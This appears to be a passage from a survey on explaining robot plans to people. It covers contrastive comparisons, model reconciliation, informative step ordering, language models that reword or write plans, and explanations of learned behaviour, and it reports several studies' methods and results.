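Without a utility function, even a well-chosen comparison may not show which plan is better. Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues (2025), in *Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans*, have a robot compare two ways to carry out the request "can you bring me a drink?" Fetching tea takes 6 tasks and 27 seconds, with a cost of 27, while fetching cola takes 8 tasks and 59 seconds, with a cost of 59. Under their rules, one plan is better than another only if it is better on every measure, so the robot can explain why tea is the better choice. The same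 rules would not rank the two corridors, because A is safer and B is quicker. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues suggest that users could add weights for such cases.

Their program leaves out whatever the two plans have in common. Across 30 pairs of plans, its text contained over 40% fewer facts at a medium level of detail, and over 70% fewer at the highest, than separate descriptions of each plan. They used formulas to measure length, speed and readability, and did not test the text on readers.

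### From a difference in cost to its cause

All of these explanations compare consequences, but a listener may want to know why the consequences differ. *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery that takes longer with truck 2 than with truck 1. Saying "Truck 2 has to take a longer route" only describes the difference. The cause is that truck 2 exceeds the weight limit on a bridge.

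A program can find such causes by removing parts of the problem until the two plans cost the same. If the cost gap disappears when the program ignores the weight limit, the limit explains the gap. Krarup and colleagues use two measures. Convergence is the share of the gap that a removal closes, and perturbation is how much the removal changes the cost of the original plan.

Suppose boxes make corridor B risky, and without them its chance of a collision would be 0.05, the same as A's. The gap in cost between the corridors is 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. If the program removes the boxes, B costs 1.5 and becomes the best route, so the robot's preferred plan is now the plan through B, and the gap is 0. Convergence is 1 − 0/0.5 = 1, which means the boxes fully explain the gap. Removing them also lowers the best cost from 2.5 to 1.5, a perturbation of 1/2.5 = 0.4, because the robot would change its route. "I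 avoided B because of the boxes" is a good explanation only if the model contains boxes. If an engineer just typed in 0.20 as B's chance of a collision, the robot can't explain where the risk comes from.

To find out whether people explain plans this way, Krarup and colleagues gave 20 people four planning problems and asked them to explain why one plan was worse than another, or why no plan existed. Of the 160 explanations, 123 gave a cause and 37 only described the difference. Of all 160, 151 cited something that a program could remove from the problem.

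People cited 265 such factors, but 48 of them made no difference to the gap. For instance, several people blamed a satellite's delay on the time it took to switch on a second instrument, although the satellite could do this while doing something else. A planner can avoid this kind of mistake by solving the problem again to check each candidate factor. The sentences that Sukkerd and colleagues' template produces would mostly count as descriptions in this study, which suggests that a good answer should include both how much worse the alternative would be and which fact makes it worse.

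### Scales, long lists and computing time

The numbers in a cost function are partly arbitrary. An engineer can double every penalty for intrusiveness and halve its weight without changing any plan, so neither number means much by itself. Khan and colleagues argue that an explanation should not change when someone rescales all the rewards, and designed theirs to meet this condition. Rescaling would change Why-Plan's phrases unless someone also rescaled the intervals.

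Explanations can also get too long when there are many quantities to compare. Sukkerd and colleagues' method gives up to three alternatives with up to two drawbacks each when there are three quantities, and could give ten alternatives with nine drawbacks each when there are ten. Wohlrab's part of Garlan's slides suggests grouping similar policies and naming each group, such as "the fast" or "the balanced". A listener could then compare a few groups before asking about a particular route.

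Each alternative also takes computing time. Why-Plan is fast because it needs only one more route. Sukkerd and colleagues want alternatives that prescribe a single action in each state, since these are easier to describe. Their program therefore needs a yes-or-no variable for every action in every state. With ten letters, the errand has 59,049 states. Even two actions in each would require 118,098 variables, and the program must solve a problem of that size once for every quantity being improved.

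### Where the weights come from

A listener who accepts the whole comparison can still ask why a collision counts as much as 10 minutes. The answer can't come from the planner, because the weight is one of its inputs. Somebody chose the weight, or a program estimated it from people's behaviour, and the cost function doesn't show which.

Wohlrab's work shows how such a number might arise. Each person with a stake in the robot compares the quantities in pairs, and a program checks that the comparisons are consistent before turning them into weights. Someone who rates speed as twice as important as safety, and safety as twice as important as privacy, should rate speed as four times as important as privacy. If the people disagree, the program suggests compromises. In one example, the suggestions are that a user could change their own ratings or "convince the safety expert to lower their preference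 for safety".

After a negotiation like this, the true answer to "why 10?" might be that three people agreed on it. A robot could only say so if somebody had recorded the negotiation, but it can always calculate how much the weight would have to change to alter its decision. The letter robot could say that it would take corridor B if a collision counted for less than 6.7 minutes. Its owner can then decide whether she agrees with the route, even if nobody can justify choosing exactly 10.

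## Choosing what to tell a particular listener

The letter robot's owner may know that it counts a collision as 10 minutes and still not understand why it took corridor A. Suppose she wrongly thinks the chance of a collision in corridor B is only 0.05, the same as in A. She then scores B at 1 + 10 × 0.05 = 1.5 and A at 2.5, so the robot seems to have made a mistake. If it explains that it took A to reach the office, or that A scores 2.5, it tells her nothing new. A complete account would include the correct chance of a collision in B, but she would have to find it among many facts she already knows. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues estimated that a robot would need 13 minutes on average to read out full descriptions of two plans.

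### Correcting the fewest facts

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) calls an explanation that uses only the robot's own model a "soliloquy". It proposes model reconciliation, in which the robot compares its model with the listener's and finds the smallest set of corrections to the listener's model that makes the robot's plan best there too. The owner needs only one correction, that B's collision probability is 0.20. She then scores B at 3, which makes A the better route in her model too.

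The formal definition uses two models. M_R is the robot's, and M_H is the listener's picture of it. Each has a starting state, a goal, and actions with preconditions, effects and costs. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π according to model M, and C*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan in M. The robot's plan π* is the cheapest in its own model, so C(π*, M_R) = C*(M_R). An explanation is a set of corrections that turns M_H into a new model M′, and it is complete if

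C(π*, M′) = C*(M′)

For the owner, the left side is 2.5 and the right side is 1.5 before the correction, and both are 2.5 afterwards. These models leave out chance and give each action a fixed cost, so the correction in them would strictly be that corridor B costs 3 instead of 1.5. Every correction must also agree with the robot's model. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without this rule, a planner could deceive the listener with explanations that contradict its own model.

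Simpler methods work less well. The robot could list every difference between the two models, which is always complete but may take a long time. Or it could list only the differences that concern actions in its plan, but the plan doesn't use corridor B, so the owner wouldn't hear the one fact that matters.

The shortest complete explanation can stop working when the listener learns more. Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm, must tuck in the arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. If a person who knows none of this asks why Fetch tucks its arm, the robot can simply answer that moving requires a tucked arm. But if the person later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, they will expect a separate step for that, and the plan will look wrong again. The robot can avoid this problem by explaining at the start that moving requires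 a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it. This explanation is longer, but the plan then remains the best one whatever else the person learns about the robot's model.

### Searching for the corrections

To see how the search works, give the owner three false beliefs. She thinks that B's collision probability is 0.05, that the robot counts a collision as 5 minutes, and that entering the mail room takes a minute longer than it does. The program starts from her model, tries single corrections, then pairs, and solves the planning problem again each time. Leaving out the time in the mail room, which adds equally to both plans, the scores are:

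| Corrected | Corridor A | Corridor B | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.25 | 1.25 | B |
| B's collision probability | 2.25 | 2 | B |
| Weight on a collision | 2.5 | 1.5 | B |
| Time to enter the mail room | 2.25 | 1.25 | B |
| Collision probability and weight | 2.5 | 3 | A |

The other two pairs fail, so the robot corrects the probability and the weight and doesn't mention the mail room. The owner now understands the route, but she may still wish that a collision counted as 5 minutes, because the robot corrected her view of its priorities without trying to change hers.

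With ten differences there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of corrections. To save time, Chakraborti and colleagues' program first tries those that involve an action in the robot's plan or in the plan the listener expects. They tested it on four problems in each of three standard planning domains. They simulated the listeners, using models made by deleting preconditions and effects at random.

| Domain | Differences between models | Corrections in the shortest complete explanation | Corrections if it must also survive later learning |
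|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld (stacking blocks) | 10 | 2–3 | 3–5 |
| Rover | 10 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| Logistics | 5 | 4–5 | 4–5 |

The robot could leave out most of the differences in BlocksWorld and Rover, but in Logistics nearly all of them mattered. The search also slows down sharply as the number of differences grows, from 18 seconds with three to nearly two hours with ten on one BlocksWorld problem. A version that needs less computation checks only a few simpler conditions, such as whether every action contributes a causal link, instead of checking that the plan is the best one. On two Logistics problems it stopped after three corrections when a complete explanation needed five, so those listeners would still have preferred another plan.

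*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* questions whether explanations should require the best plan. For problems that mix discrete steps with continuous quantities, no program can find the best plan in every case.

### How people use corrections

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) is a follow-up with human participants that used maps of a building after a disaster. Participants first played the robot and explained a route to a teammate whose map showed the rubble in the wrong places. The 12 participants with no length limit mostly listed every difference between the maps. Another 10, who had to use as little information as possible, mostly gave the shortest complete explanation. People can evidently find the shortest complete explanation, but they don't seem to bother when the full list is short.

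Twenty-seven people judged whether a robot's route was the best one, and could give up a few points to see corrections to their own map. Those who asked for corrections were usually right. The study had no group that had to judge the same routes without corrections, so it can't show how much the corrections helped.

Participants also asked for an explanation in about a third of the cases where the route was already the best one on their own map. Model reconciliation assumes that a listener with the right facts will see which plan is best, as a planner would. Real listeners may also need help comparing the plans, such as being shown the two corridors' scores.

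Sometimes people need less than the shortest complete explanation. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019) trained a decision tree on the responses of 38 users to predict which messages would make a robot's actions understandable. The tree predicted that users would accept an inspection once they knew that fragile boxes need inspecting at that station. Users could work out for themselves that the box was fragile. Similarly, someone who watches a robot drive through a corridor she thought was blocked doesn't need to be told that the corridor is clear.

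### Telling the most informative steps first

Some listeners have no false beliefs about the robot but don't know what it is doing. For them, *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (Persiani and Hellström, 2025) presents a way to choose which actions to mention, based on how much the listener would learn from each.

Imagine a visitor who knows that the robot will fetch either the letter or a parcel from the mail room and take either corridor. She considers all four plans equally likely, so her uncertainty about the real one is −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits. The information gain of a statement is the amount by which it lowers this number:

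| Statement | Plans it fits | Uncertainty left | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I will enter the mail room" | 4 | 2 bits | 0 |
| "I will pick up the letter" | 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| "I will take corridor A" | 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| "I will pick up the letter and take corridor A" | 1 | 0 | 2 bits |

In general, the program chooses the statement *o* with the highest value of

log P(o | π_R) − log E[P(o | π)]

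where π_R is the robot's plan, P(o | π) is the probability of hearing *o* if the robot has plan π, and E is the average over the plans the listener thinks possible. An action scores highly if it belongs to the robot's plan and to few others. An action outside the robot's plan scores minus infinity, so the program never selects a false statement. To choose several actions, it scores every combination of that size. That is 45 combinations for two actions out of ten, but 184,756 for ten out of twenty.

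Most earlier systems, including Rosenthal and colleagues' route narrator, go through a plan from start to finish. The visitor would first hear about the mail room, which tells her nothing. Persiani and Hellström compared three orders in a simulated warehouse, where a robot had to collect two objects and leave by one of three doors. For one ten-step plan, the first three statements were roughly these:

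| | Plan order | Reverse order | Most informative first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go to the central corridor | Leave by the bottom door | Grab a red circle |
| 2 | Reach the warehouse doors | Go to the right corridor | Grab a blue cube |
| 3 | Enter the blue warehouse | Reach the warehouse doors | Leave by the bottom door |

Ten participants read such statements one at a time and tried to pick the robot's goal from three options. When the most informative statements came first, participants were right 85% of the time after reading a fifth of the plan, or about two statements. They needed half the plan to reach the same accuracy when the statements came in reverse order, and almost all of it when they came in plan order.

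Ten people is a small sample, and the task favours this method because it tests only whether they can guess the goal. The most informative statements nearly state the goal, so a robot that just stated its goal might do as well. Plan order is still better for someone who has to follow or supervise the steps. In the example, the robot grabs the blue cube before the red circle. Persiani and Hellström's published algorithm puts the chosen actions back into plan order before the robot speaks, which would avoid confusion about the order.

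### Leaving out what two plans share

To compare two plans, Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues' robot uses an ontology, a formal vocabulary of kinds of things and the relations between them, and stores each fact as a triple, such as ⟨bringing tea, has cost, tea cost⟩. Their program, ACXON, builds a narrative in three stages:

1. It collects facts about both plans. The lowest level of detail includes only direct comparisons, such as which plan is faster. The middle level adds each plan's tasks and qualities, and the highest adds values such as "2 minutes" and the order of the tasks.
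2. It deletes every fact that is the same for both plans, together with any further facts attached to it.
3. It groups the remaining facts by relation and joins contrasting ones with "while".

For the letter errand, ACXON would leave out the mail room, the pick-up and the handover, and keep the two corridors and their times. How well this works depends on how the planner names things. When the robot compares fetching tea with fetching cola, the narrative lists "T5-give object" for tea and "T7-give object" for cola as a difference because the task has a different number in each plan, even though the robot hands over a drink in both.

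The narratives would take about 9 seconds to read aloud at the lowest level of detail, 101 seconds at the middle level and 259 at the highest. Comparing plans only on qualities such as cost shortens the narratives further, and in the drinks example it reduces the facts collected from 15 to 7. The wording is awkward ("'bringing tea' is better plan than and is cheaper plan than 'bringing cola'"), and *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite it.

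At a given level of detail, ACXON gives every listener the same narrative, whatever they believe. This is a weakness when a listener is wrong about something the plans share. If the visitor thinks the letter is already in the office, she needs to hear that the robot will pick it up in the mail room, but ACXON leaves that out because it happens in both plans. But it has a practical advantage over model reconciliation and information gain, because the robot doesn't have to guess anyone's beliefs.

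### When the robot guesses wrong

Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the robot has the listener's model in the same planning language as its own. Persiani and Hellström assume that the listener knows how the robot plans. In practice, the robot has to guess what the listener knows. Suppose the owner knows about the risk in corridor B but wrongly thinks that A takes 3 minutes. She scores A at 3.5 and B at 3. A robot that expects her to be wrong about B will tell her that B's collision probability is 0.20, which is true and relevant but doesn't correct her mistake about A.

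One solution is to look for an explanation that works for every model the listener might have. The robot would then correct her beliefs about both B's risk and A's time, so the explanation gets longer as the robot becomes less certain what she believes.

Another approach is to update the guess during a conversation. *Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2025) assigns a probability to each model the listener might have. If the robot thinks the owner is equally likely to be wrong about B's risk or A's time, each possibility starts at 0.5. When she says that B is crowded and seems 90% sure, the probability that she is wrong about B's risk drops to 0.1, and the probability that she is wrong about A's time rises to 0.9. The program also learns how each person's stated confidence relates to what they believe. In a study of 184 people who discussed a venue for a team event with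 an AI assistant, it predicted their rankings of four viewpoints better than earlier methods did in almost every round. It was no better than a plain probability update at estimating how strongly they believed individual arguments.

The robot can also use the listener's objections to find out what she is wrong about. *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) defines a dialogue with four moves, which are to ask, support, refute and say that you understand. For example, the owner asks why the robot didn't take B, and the robot cites the risk. She objects that A takes 3 minutes, and the robot replies that it takes 2. The aim is for her to understand the decision, even if she doesn't agree with it.

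Vasileiou and colleagues compared two ways of explaining a robot's behavior to 97 people who had to find out why a home robot was offline. One group got a single explanation, computed by model reconciliation from the researchers' assumptions about what participants believed. The other group could choose follow-up questions from a prepared list. On four multiple-choice questions, the first group averaged 0.30 correct answers and the second 2.60. Random guessing would average 1, so the first group did worse than chance, probably because the introduction contained misleading clues. For example, it suggested that a flashing light meant the internet port was in use, when the battery was actually low.

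The size of the gap is weaker evidence about dialogue itself than it seems, because the test covered four separate faults and people who asked more questions could hear about more of them. Those who stopped after one question averaged 1.18 and those who continued averaged 3.02, although the second group may also have been more motivated. *On Model Reconciliation* (Dung and Son, 2022) had earlier proposed a dialogue for robots that don't know the listener's model, but did not test it on people.

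### When the listener is right

All of this assumes that the robot's model is correct. If someone cleared corridor B this morning, the owner's figure of 0.05 may be right and the robot's 0.20 out of date. In that case, a robot that corrected her would replace a true belief with a false one. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) therefore proposes a dialogue that can change the robot's model or the person's.

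Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, built a system like this for a robot arm on a wheelchair. It infers the user's mistake from the question alone. If a user asks why the robot can't grasp the "greenish cup", a language model searches the robot's records in a fixed order. It checks whether the records include such an object, whether the robot can grasp it now, whether the robot has detected one in the room, and whether a precondition is missing. The system bases its answer on the first check that explains the problem. If the user replies "But the microwave is open!", the robot can change its own record.

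In tests on recorded situations, the system was right every time about whether an object was missing from the robot's records, and 79% of the time about missing preconditions. The same language model did much worse when it had only the camera image and a general description of the robot, which supports the case for explicit records.

Many of the errors came from names. The robot stored a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", and the language model sometimes misread it as an Ikea bag. With a short dictionary of such terms, accuracy on preconditions rose to 92%. This kind of explanation depends on names that a language model can interpret, even though names make no difference to the planner. Besch and colleagues have not yet tested the system in a user study. They also leave open what should happen when a user confidently corrects a robot that was right.

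### Doing what the listener expects

A robot can avoid explaining itself by choosing a plan that already makes sense to the listener. If the owner expects corridor B, the robot could take it. By the robot's own score, where lower is better, that route gets 3 instead of 2.5, but it may be worth taking if an explanation would take her more than half a minute.

*Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017) also considers plans in between, which need a shorter explanation than the robot's best plan. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (2019) adds the cost of explaining to the cost of the plan, or chooses the easiest to explain among equally good plans. In the disaster building, the averages were:

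| Plan | Corrections needed | Cost to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| In between | 1 | 8.5 |
| What the listener expects | 0 | 16 |

Avoiding two or three corrections nearly tripled the cost of the route. Doing what the listener expects also leaves her mistake uncorrected. The owner would still believe that corridor B is as safe as A, and might send the next visitor through B.

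## Using language models to word or write the plan

The methods described so far choose which facts a listener should hear, but most of them word those facts with templates, so the explanations are often stiff or very long. A large language model can express the same facts fluently, but it can describe events that never happened just as fluently, so its explanations are only as reliable as the source of its facts. In some systems, the model rewords an account that another program derived from the plan. In others, it handles the conversation while a planner computes the answers. A language model can also narrate sensor records or write the plan itself.

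Suppose the letter robot's planner supplies this account: "I took corridor A. It takes 2 minutes, with an estimated 0.05 chance of a collision. Corridor B takes 1 minute, with an estimated 0.20. I count a collision as 10 minutes." A language model could spoil it in several ways:

| Error | New sentence | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Added fact | "Corridor B was full of boxes." | The account gives B's risk but no reason for it |
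| Lost qualification | "Corridor A is the better route." | This holds only if a collision counts for more than about 6.7 minutes |
| Changed cause | "I took corridor A to save time." | A is slower, and the robot took it to lower the risk |

All of these sound natural, and the one about the boxes might even be true.

### Rewording an existing account

*Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* starts from the narratives that ACXON builds by comparing two plans. The researchers recorded 18 runs of a task in which a robot arm and a person inspect 12 metal cases for computer drives. ACXON described each of the 153 possible pairs of runs at three levels of detail. The researchers then asked gpt-oss:20b, an OpenAI model small enough for a single graphics card, to shorten each narrative and simplify its language while keeping the meaning.

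| | Lowest detail | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in ACXON's narrative | 28 | 742 | 1,789 |
| Words in the new version | 19 | 105 | 132 |
| Reading ease of ACXON's narrative | 87 | 68 | 48 |
| Reading ease of the new version | 86 | 81 | 85 |
| Similarity between the two | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.79 |

Reading ease is the Flesch score, which rises as words and sentences get shorter. At the highest level of detail, the new version cuts the listening time from 12 minutes to less than a minute.

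The researchers take the similarity scores as evidence that the model kept the meaning. They calculate each score by counting how often each word occurs in the two texts, leaving out common words such as "and" and "the". If **a** and **b** are the two lists of counts, the score is **a**·**b** / (|**a**| |**b**|). It is 1 when both texts use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 when they share none.

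This score ignores word order. If the original sentence is "Tea is faster and cheaper than cola," the false version "Cola is faster and cheaper than tea" scores 1 because it has the same words. The true version "Tea saves time and money compared with cola" shares only "tea" and "cola" with the original, so it scores 2 / (√4 × √6) ≈ 0.41. A model that swapped the two plans throughout could therefore get a perfect score.

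In the researchers' example, the model kept every number. Plan X takes 28.20 time units and has a cost of 0, while plan Y takes 40.35 and has a cost of 3. The text also describes X as typical and Y as atypical. When the researchers asked for a shorter version, the model left out that Y is atypical. Even the longer version could mislead a listener, because "cost" in these runs means the number of times the robot was unsure about a case and left it to the person. ACXON's narrative doesn't include this definition, so a model given only the narrative can't explain it.

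The researchers also read through the output for odd formats or content. They found one 941-word text that was much harder to read than its 4,876-word original, and they advise users to inspect the explanations for their own tasks. Such inspection can catch strange-looking text but would miss two swapped numbers in a short, clear explanation. They did not test the explanations on listeners, and they acknowledge that they would have learned more from a user study about how well the system adapts to requests.

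A better check would compare each claim with its source. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to detect whether a text contains statements that its source doesn't support, and to explain its decision. It outperformed general-purpose models such as GPT-5.2 on 12 varied tasks. A checker of this kind might well catch the swap of tea and cola. For numbers, an ordinary program would be enough, since ACXON's facts are already machine-readable. The program could check that the new text still gives 28.20 as the time for plan X.

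### Leaving the answers to a planner

A language model that only rewords an account can't answer questions the account doesn't cover. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses language models to translate between the user and a planning system. Users plan a family's afternoon with more goals than can fit. The planning system calculates conflicts, which are sets of goals that can't all be achieved together, although any smaller selection from the set can. It also calculates corrections, which are minimal sets of goals to drop so that the rest become possible. If cooking dinner and driving the children to a match both take up the evening, the two goals form a conflict, and dropping either one is a correction.

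Suppose the current plan includes the match and the user asks, "How can I find time to cook dinner?" The system then goes through three steps:

1. A language model classifies this as a question about how to achieve a goal, and identifies the goal as cooking dinner.
2. A conventional program calculates what the user would have to give up, which is the match.
3. Another language model words the result: "You'd need to cancel the sports match."

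The facts come from the calculation, but a language model can introduce errors when it translates the question or the answer. The interface shows users its interpretation of their question so they can notice mistakes. Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 questions by hand and found that the model had translated 91 correctly. Some of the errors were unnecessary requests for clarification, which only waste time. In others, the model treated a new question as a follow-up and skipped the calculation, so the answer had no new result to draw on. The researchers instructed the model that words the answers to use only the conflicts and corrections it receives, but did not measure whether it followed this instruction.

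The system can lose a qualification even before a language model words the answer. When someone asks "Can I cook dinner?", the system assumes that they want to keep everything already in the plan. Its template answer is "It is not possible", which omits that cooking dinner would be possible without the match.

Fouilhé and colleagues compared two interfaces with 131 participants, who had 15 minutes to choose among 19 goals with 224 conflicts. Each goal was worth points, but the planner and the language models had no access to these values. One group picked questions from a fixed list and read template answers. The other group could type their own questions or click on ones a language model suggested.

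| | Templates (65 people) | Language models (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, out of 27 | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| People who reached 27 | 9 | 10 |
| Average time | 14.0 minutes | 13.9 minutes |
| Average number of questions | 22.8 | 11.4 |

The language-model group asked significantly fewer questions, an average of 11.4, but one question could cover several goals, and these led to about 42 calculations. This group also rated the explanations as more helpful. Planning scores did not differ significantly between the groups, so there is evidence that people liked the conversation more, but not that it improved their planning. Within the language-model group, participants who asked more questions scored higher, though they may have been more motivated. The scores are also a weak test of whether the answers were true, because participants could check any suggestion by requesting a new plan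 and seeing whether one existed.

*Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* measures errors in the answers directly. Its assistant can run a rover's planner under new conditions, simulate the route many times, and look up mission documents and the planner's code. The researchers wrote 115 questions and scored faithfulness as the share of factual claims in an answer that the tools and data support. These are the results with GPT-5.4 as the assistant:

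| What the model could use | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| The question only | 26.7% |
| The question and instructions | 56.1% |
| Also the planner and simulator | 72.6% |
| Also the documents, code and stored results | 90.9% |

A second language model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored the answers. On a sample of 50 answers that the researchers labelled by hand, it agreed with them 87.8% of the time. When the two models swapped roles, GPT-5.4 agreed with the researchers only half the time, no better than chance, so the 65.3% it gave Claude's answers is unreliable.

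The remaining errors include an added fact and a changed cause. Asked how much of the 24-hour budget was left, GPT-5.4 correctly answered 3.85 hours. Claude added that one part of the route contributed 1.4 hours of this, a number that no tool had supplied. Asked how the planner weighs ice against uncertainty when it picks drill sites, the assistant sometimes gave the correct formula, a weighted sum, and sometimes claimed that the planner goes by the value of the ice and uses uncertainty only to break ties. With a weighted sum, the rover can choose a site that scientists know less about over a slightly richer one, which someone who believed the second answer would not expect. The researchers found that unfaithful answers were about things that the planner's program handles but the retrieved documents don't discuss.

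An explanation can also score well on faithfulness while answering the wrong question. The assistant used all the expected tools with the expected settings for only 46.8% of the questions, though it could sometimes reach a correct answer another way. If the letter robot's owner asks what would happen with corridor A blocked and the program blocks B instead, even a perfect report of the new plan will mislead her.

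### Narrating sensor records

*I Can Tell What I Am Doing* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) presents RONAR, an earlier system that uses a language model to narrate a one-armed mobile robot's household tasks from the robot's own records. RONAR selects moments when the camera image or the joints have changed a lot, or when the robot starts a new step. For each moment, it summarizes the robot's surroundings, the positions of its parts and its progress through the task. GPT-4o then writes a narration from these summaries and what it has already told the user.

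This frame selection can lose facts before GPT-4o writes anything. It cut an average of 1,018 frames per task to about 30, but only 62% of the robot's failures fell within 1.5 seconds of a selected frame.

Twenty-four people rated narrations for naturalness, informativeness, coherence and overall quality. RONAR averaged 4.50 out of 5 for overall quality, and the next best method averaged 4.13. None of the four ratings measured whether the narration was true. In a separate test of causes, experts compared RONAR's explanations of failures with ones that people had written. RONAR did 19% better on this test than a version that used only camera images, so the robot's internal records and task steps helped. In another test, participants found and explained failures faster with RONAR's narration than with raw video.

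One published example shows errors that the ratings could have missed. The robot has reached a microwave and is about to open it. RONAR's narration says that the robot has detected no other objects nearby, "ensuring a clear path", but a lack of detections doesn't ensure that the path is clear. A simpler method gave the camera image and raw data straight to a model, which wrote that the robot had already opened the microwave. It based this on the completion of a step called "NAVIGATE_TO_OPEN_MICROWAVE", but that step only takes the robot to the microwave. RONAR's narration says the robot has not yet opened the door, so at least one of the two narrations is wrong. Participants rated the simpler method's narrations 4.06 out of 5 on average for informativeness.

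### When the language model writes the plan

*SHRIMP* (Schroder, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) lets people program a two-armed robot by describing a task, such as clearing a table. GPT-5.1 writes a plan from the request, the positions of the objects and a list of available actions. Users can open each action to see the smaller movements inside it, change the order or the numbers, and try the plan in a simulator before the robot carries it out. Because the robot executes this same plan, the text reliably describes what the robot will try to do.

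Thirty-five people tried the full system, a version that showed only the main steps, and one that hid the plan. With the full system they felt more in control than when they couldn't see the plan (3.50 against 3.15 out of 5) and found the robot clearer (4.77 against 4.34 out of 7). Showing only the main steps made no significant difference to either rating, and task success didn't differ significantly between versions. Schroder and colleagues used a questionnaire to ask people whether they felt they understood the robot, but did not test whether they could predict its actions. Six participants complained that similar requests led to different plans.

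Users can see all the steps of such a plan without learning the reasons for them. In one plan for setting a table, the left arm lifts a bowl, the right arm moves, and then the left arm carries the bowl to the centre. The plan gives the coordinates for the right arm but no reason for moving it. A separate safety program, which moves one arm away when the two would come too close, probably added this step. If so, the step was meant to keep the arms apart, but the system did not record that reason in the plan.

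If engineers wrote preconditions and effects for SHRIMP's actions, a program could recover the causal links by working backwards from the goal, as with any other finished plan. It could not recover a utility function this way, because GPT-5.1 did not use a stated one to choose the plan. For example, in a plan for preparing a snack, the left arm pours from both cups. If the user asks why the robot doesn't use the right arm for one of them, the system has no comparison of the two options to report.

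A language model can easily be made to write reasons as well. The prompt in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) requires a reason for every action and a statement that the reasoning is correct. For the letter errand, the model might write that the robot must pick up the letter before it can hand it over, which matches a causal link. But the prompt requires a reason and a confirmation even for an action whose preconditions don't hold, so their presence doesn't show that the action is valid. The same doubt applies to the reasoning that some learned policies write before they act.

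An explicit model of the actions can expose mistakes like these. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed 30 people plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms. Half of the language model's plans were wrong. Some participants also saw explanations that named the broken precondition or the missed goal. People judged an average of 1.76 out of 2 plans correctly with explanations and 1.52 without. This comparison is weak, because the explanations also stated whether the plan was correct, and people read them before judging it. Chen and colleagues wrote the explanations themselves, so the study didn't test whether reasons written by the language model would have helped people or misled them.

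## Explaining behaviour that is partly or wholly learned

Engineers can replace parts of a planner's model with learned components, and an end-to-end policy replaces all of it. The more of the model is learned, the less obvious it is what an explanation describes. "I took corridor A because there are boxes in B" could state a rule that the robot used to plan, describe a pattern that a program found in the robot's past trips, or repeat what people have often written about similar trips.

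### Learned rules and learned estimates

A planner can use learned preconditions in the same way as handwritten ones. *Axiom Learning and Belief Tracing for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics* (Mota and Sridharan, 2020) describes a robot that arranges objects on a table and extends its own rules. The robot looks for a missing precondition when an action doesn't have the expected effect, and for a missing effect when something unexpected happens. To find a missing precondition, it simulates the action from different starting states, fits a decision tree to the outcomes and turns the branches into rules, keeping those that also hold for new examples.

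When asked why it didn't put a blue cube on a tennis ball, the robot answers that the ball has an irregular surface. The planner rejected the action because of a rule about irregular surfaces, so the answer is faithful whether an engineer wrote the rule or the robot learned it.

Other planners learn numbers. In *Generating High-Quality Explanations for Navigation in Partially-Revealed Environments* (2021), Stein studied a simulated robot that has to reach a place it can't see yet. It chooses among the boundaries between explored and unexplored space, such as a doorway or the end of a visible stretch of hallway. For each boundary, a neural network takes a panoramic image and estimates three quantities: the probability P that the way past it leads to the goal, the remaining distance R_S if it does, and the distance R_E that the robot would waste if it doesn't. With D as the distance to the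 boundary, the planner scores each option *a* as

Q(a) = D + P × R_S + (1 − P) × (R_E + lowest Q among the other options)

Suppose the letter robot is looking for an office on a floor it has no map of, and it can take either a doorway or a hallway. The network gives the doorway a 0.9 chance of leading to the office, 100 metres away by that route. If the doorway led to a dead end, the robot would travel 40 metres going in and coming back. For simplicity, the hallway is certain to reach the office in 120 metres. Trying the doorway first gives an expected distance of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (40 + 120) = 106 metres, so the robot goes through the doorway. The expected distances would be equal if the doorway's chance were 2/3. If someone asks why it didn't follow the hallway, the robot can answer that it would have done so if it had given the doorway less than a 67% chance.

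Stein's program finds such changes by adjusting the network in small steps until the planner chooses the other option. It then reports how the estimates have changed, usually for only the four that matter most. In a plain-language post with the same title, Stein (2021) gives the example of a robot that enters a classroom instead of following a hallway. The robot's explanation is that it would have followed the hallway if it had put the classroom's chance of leading to the goal at 10% instead of 90%, and the hallway's at 95% instead of 75%.

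These sentences describe only some of the numbers that the planner used. All the estimates come from the same network, so adjusting the network also shifts estimates that the explanation doesn't mention. Someone who changed only the numbers in the sentence might find that the planner still preferred the classroom.

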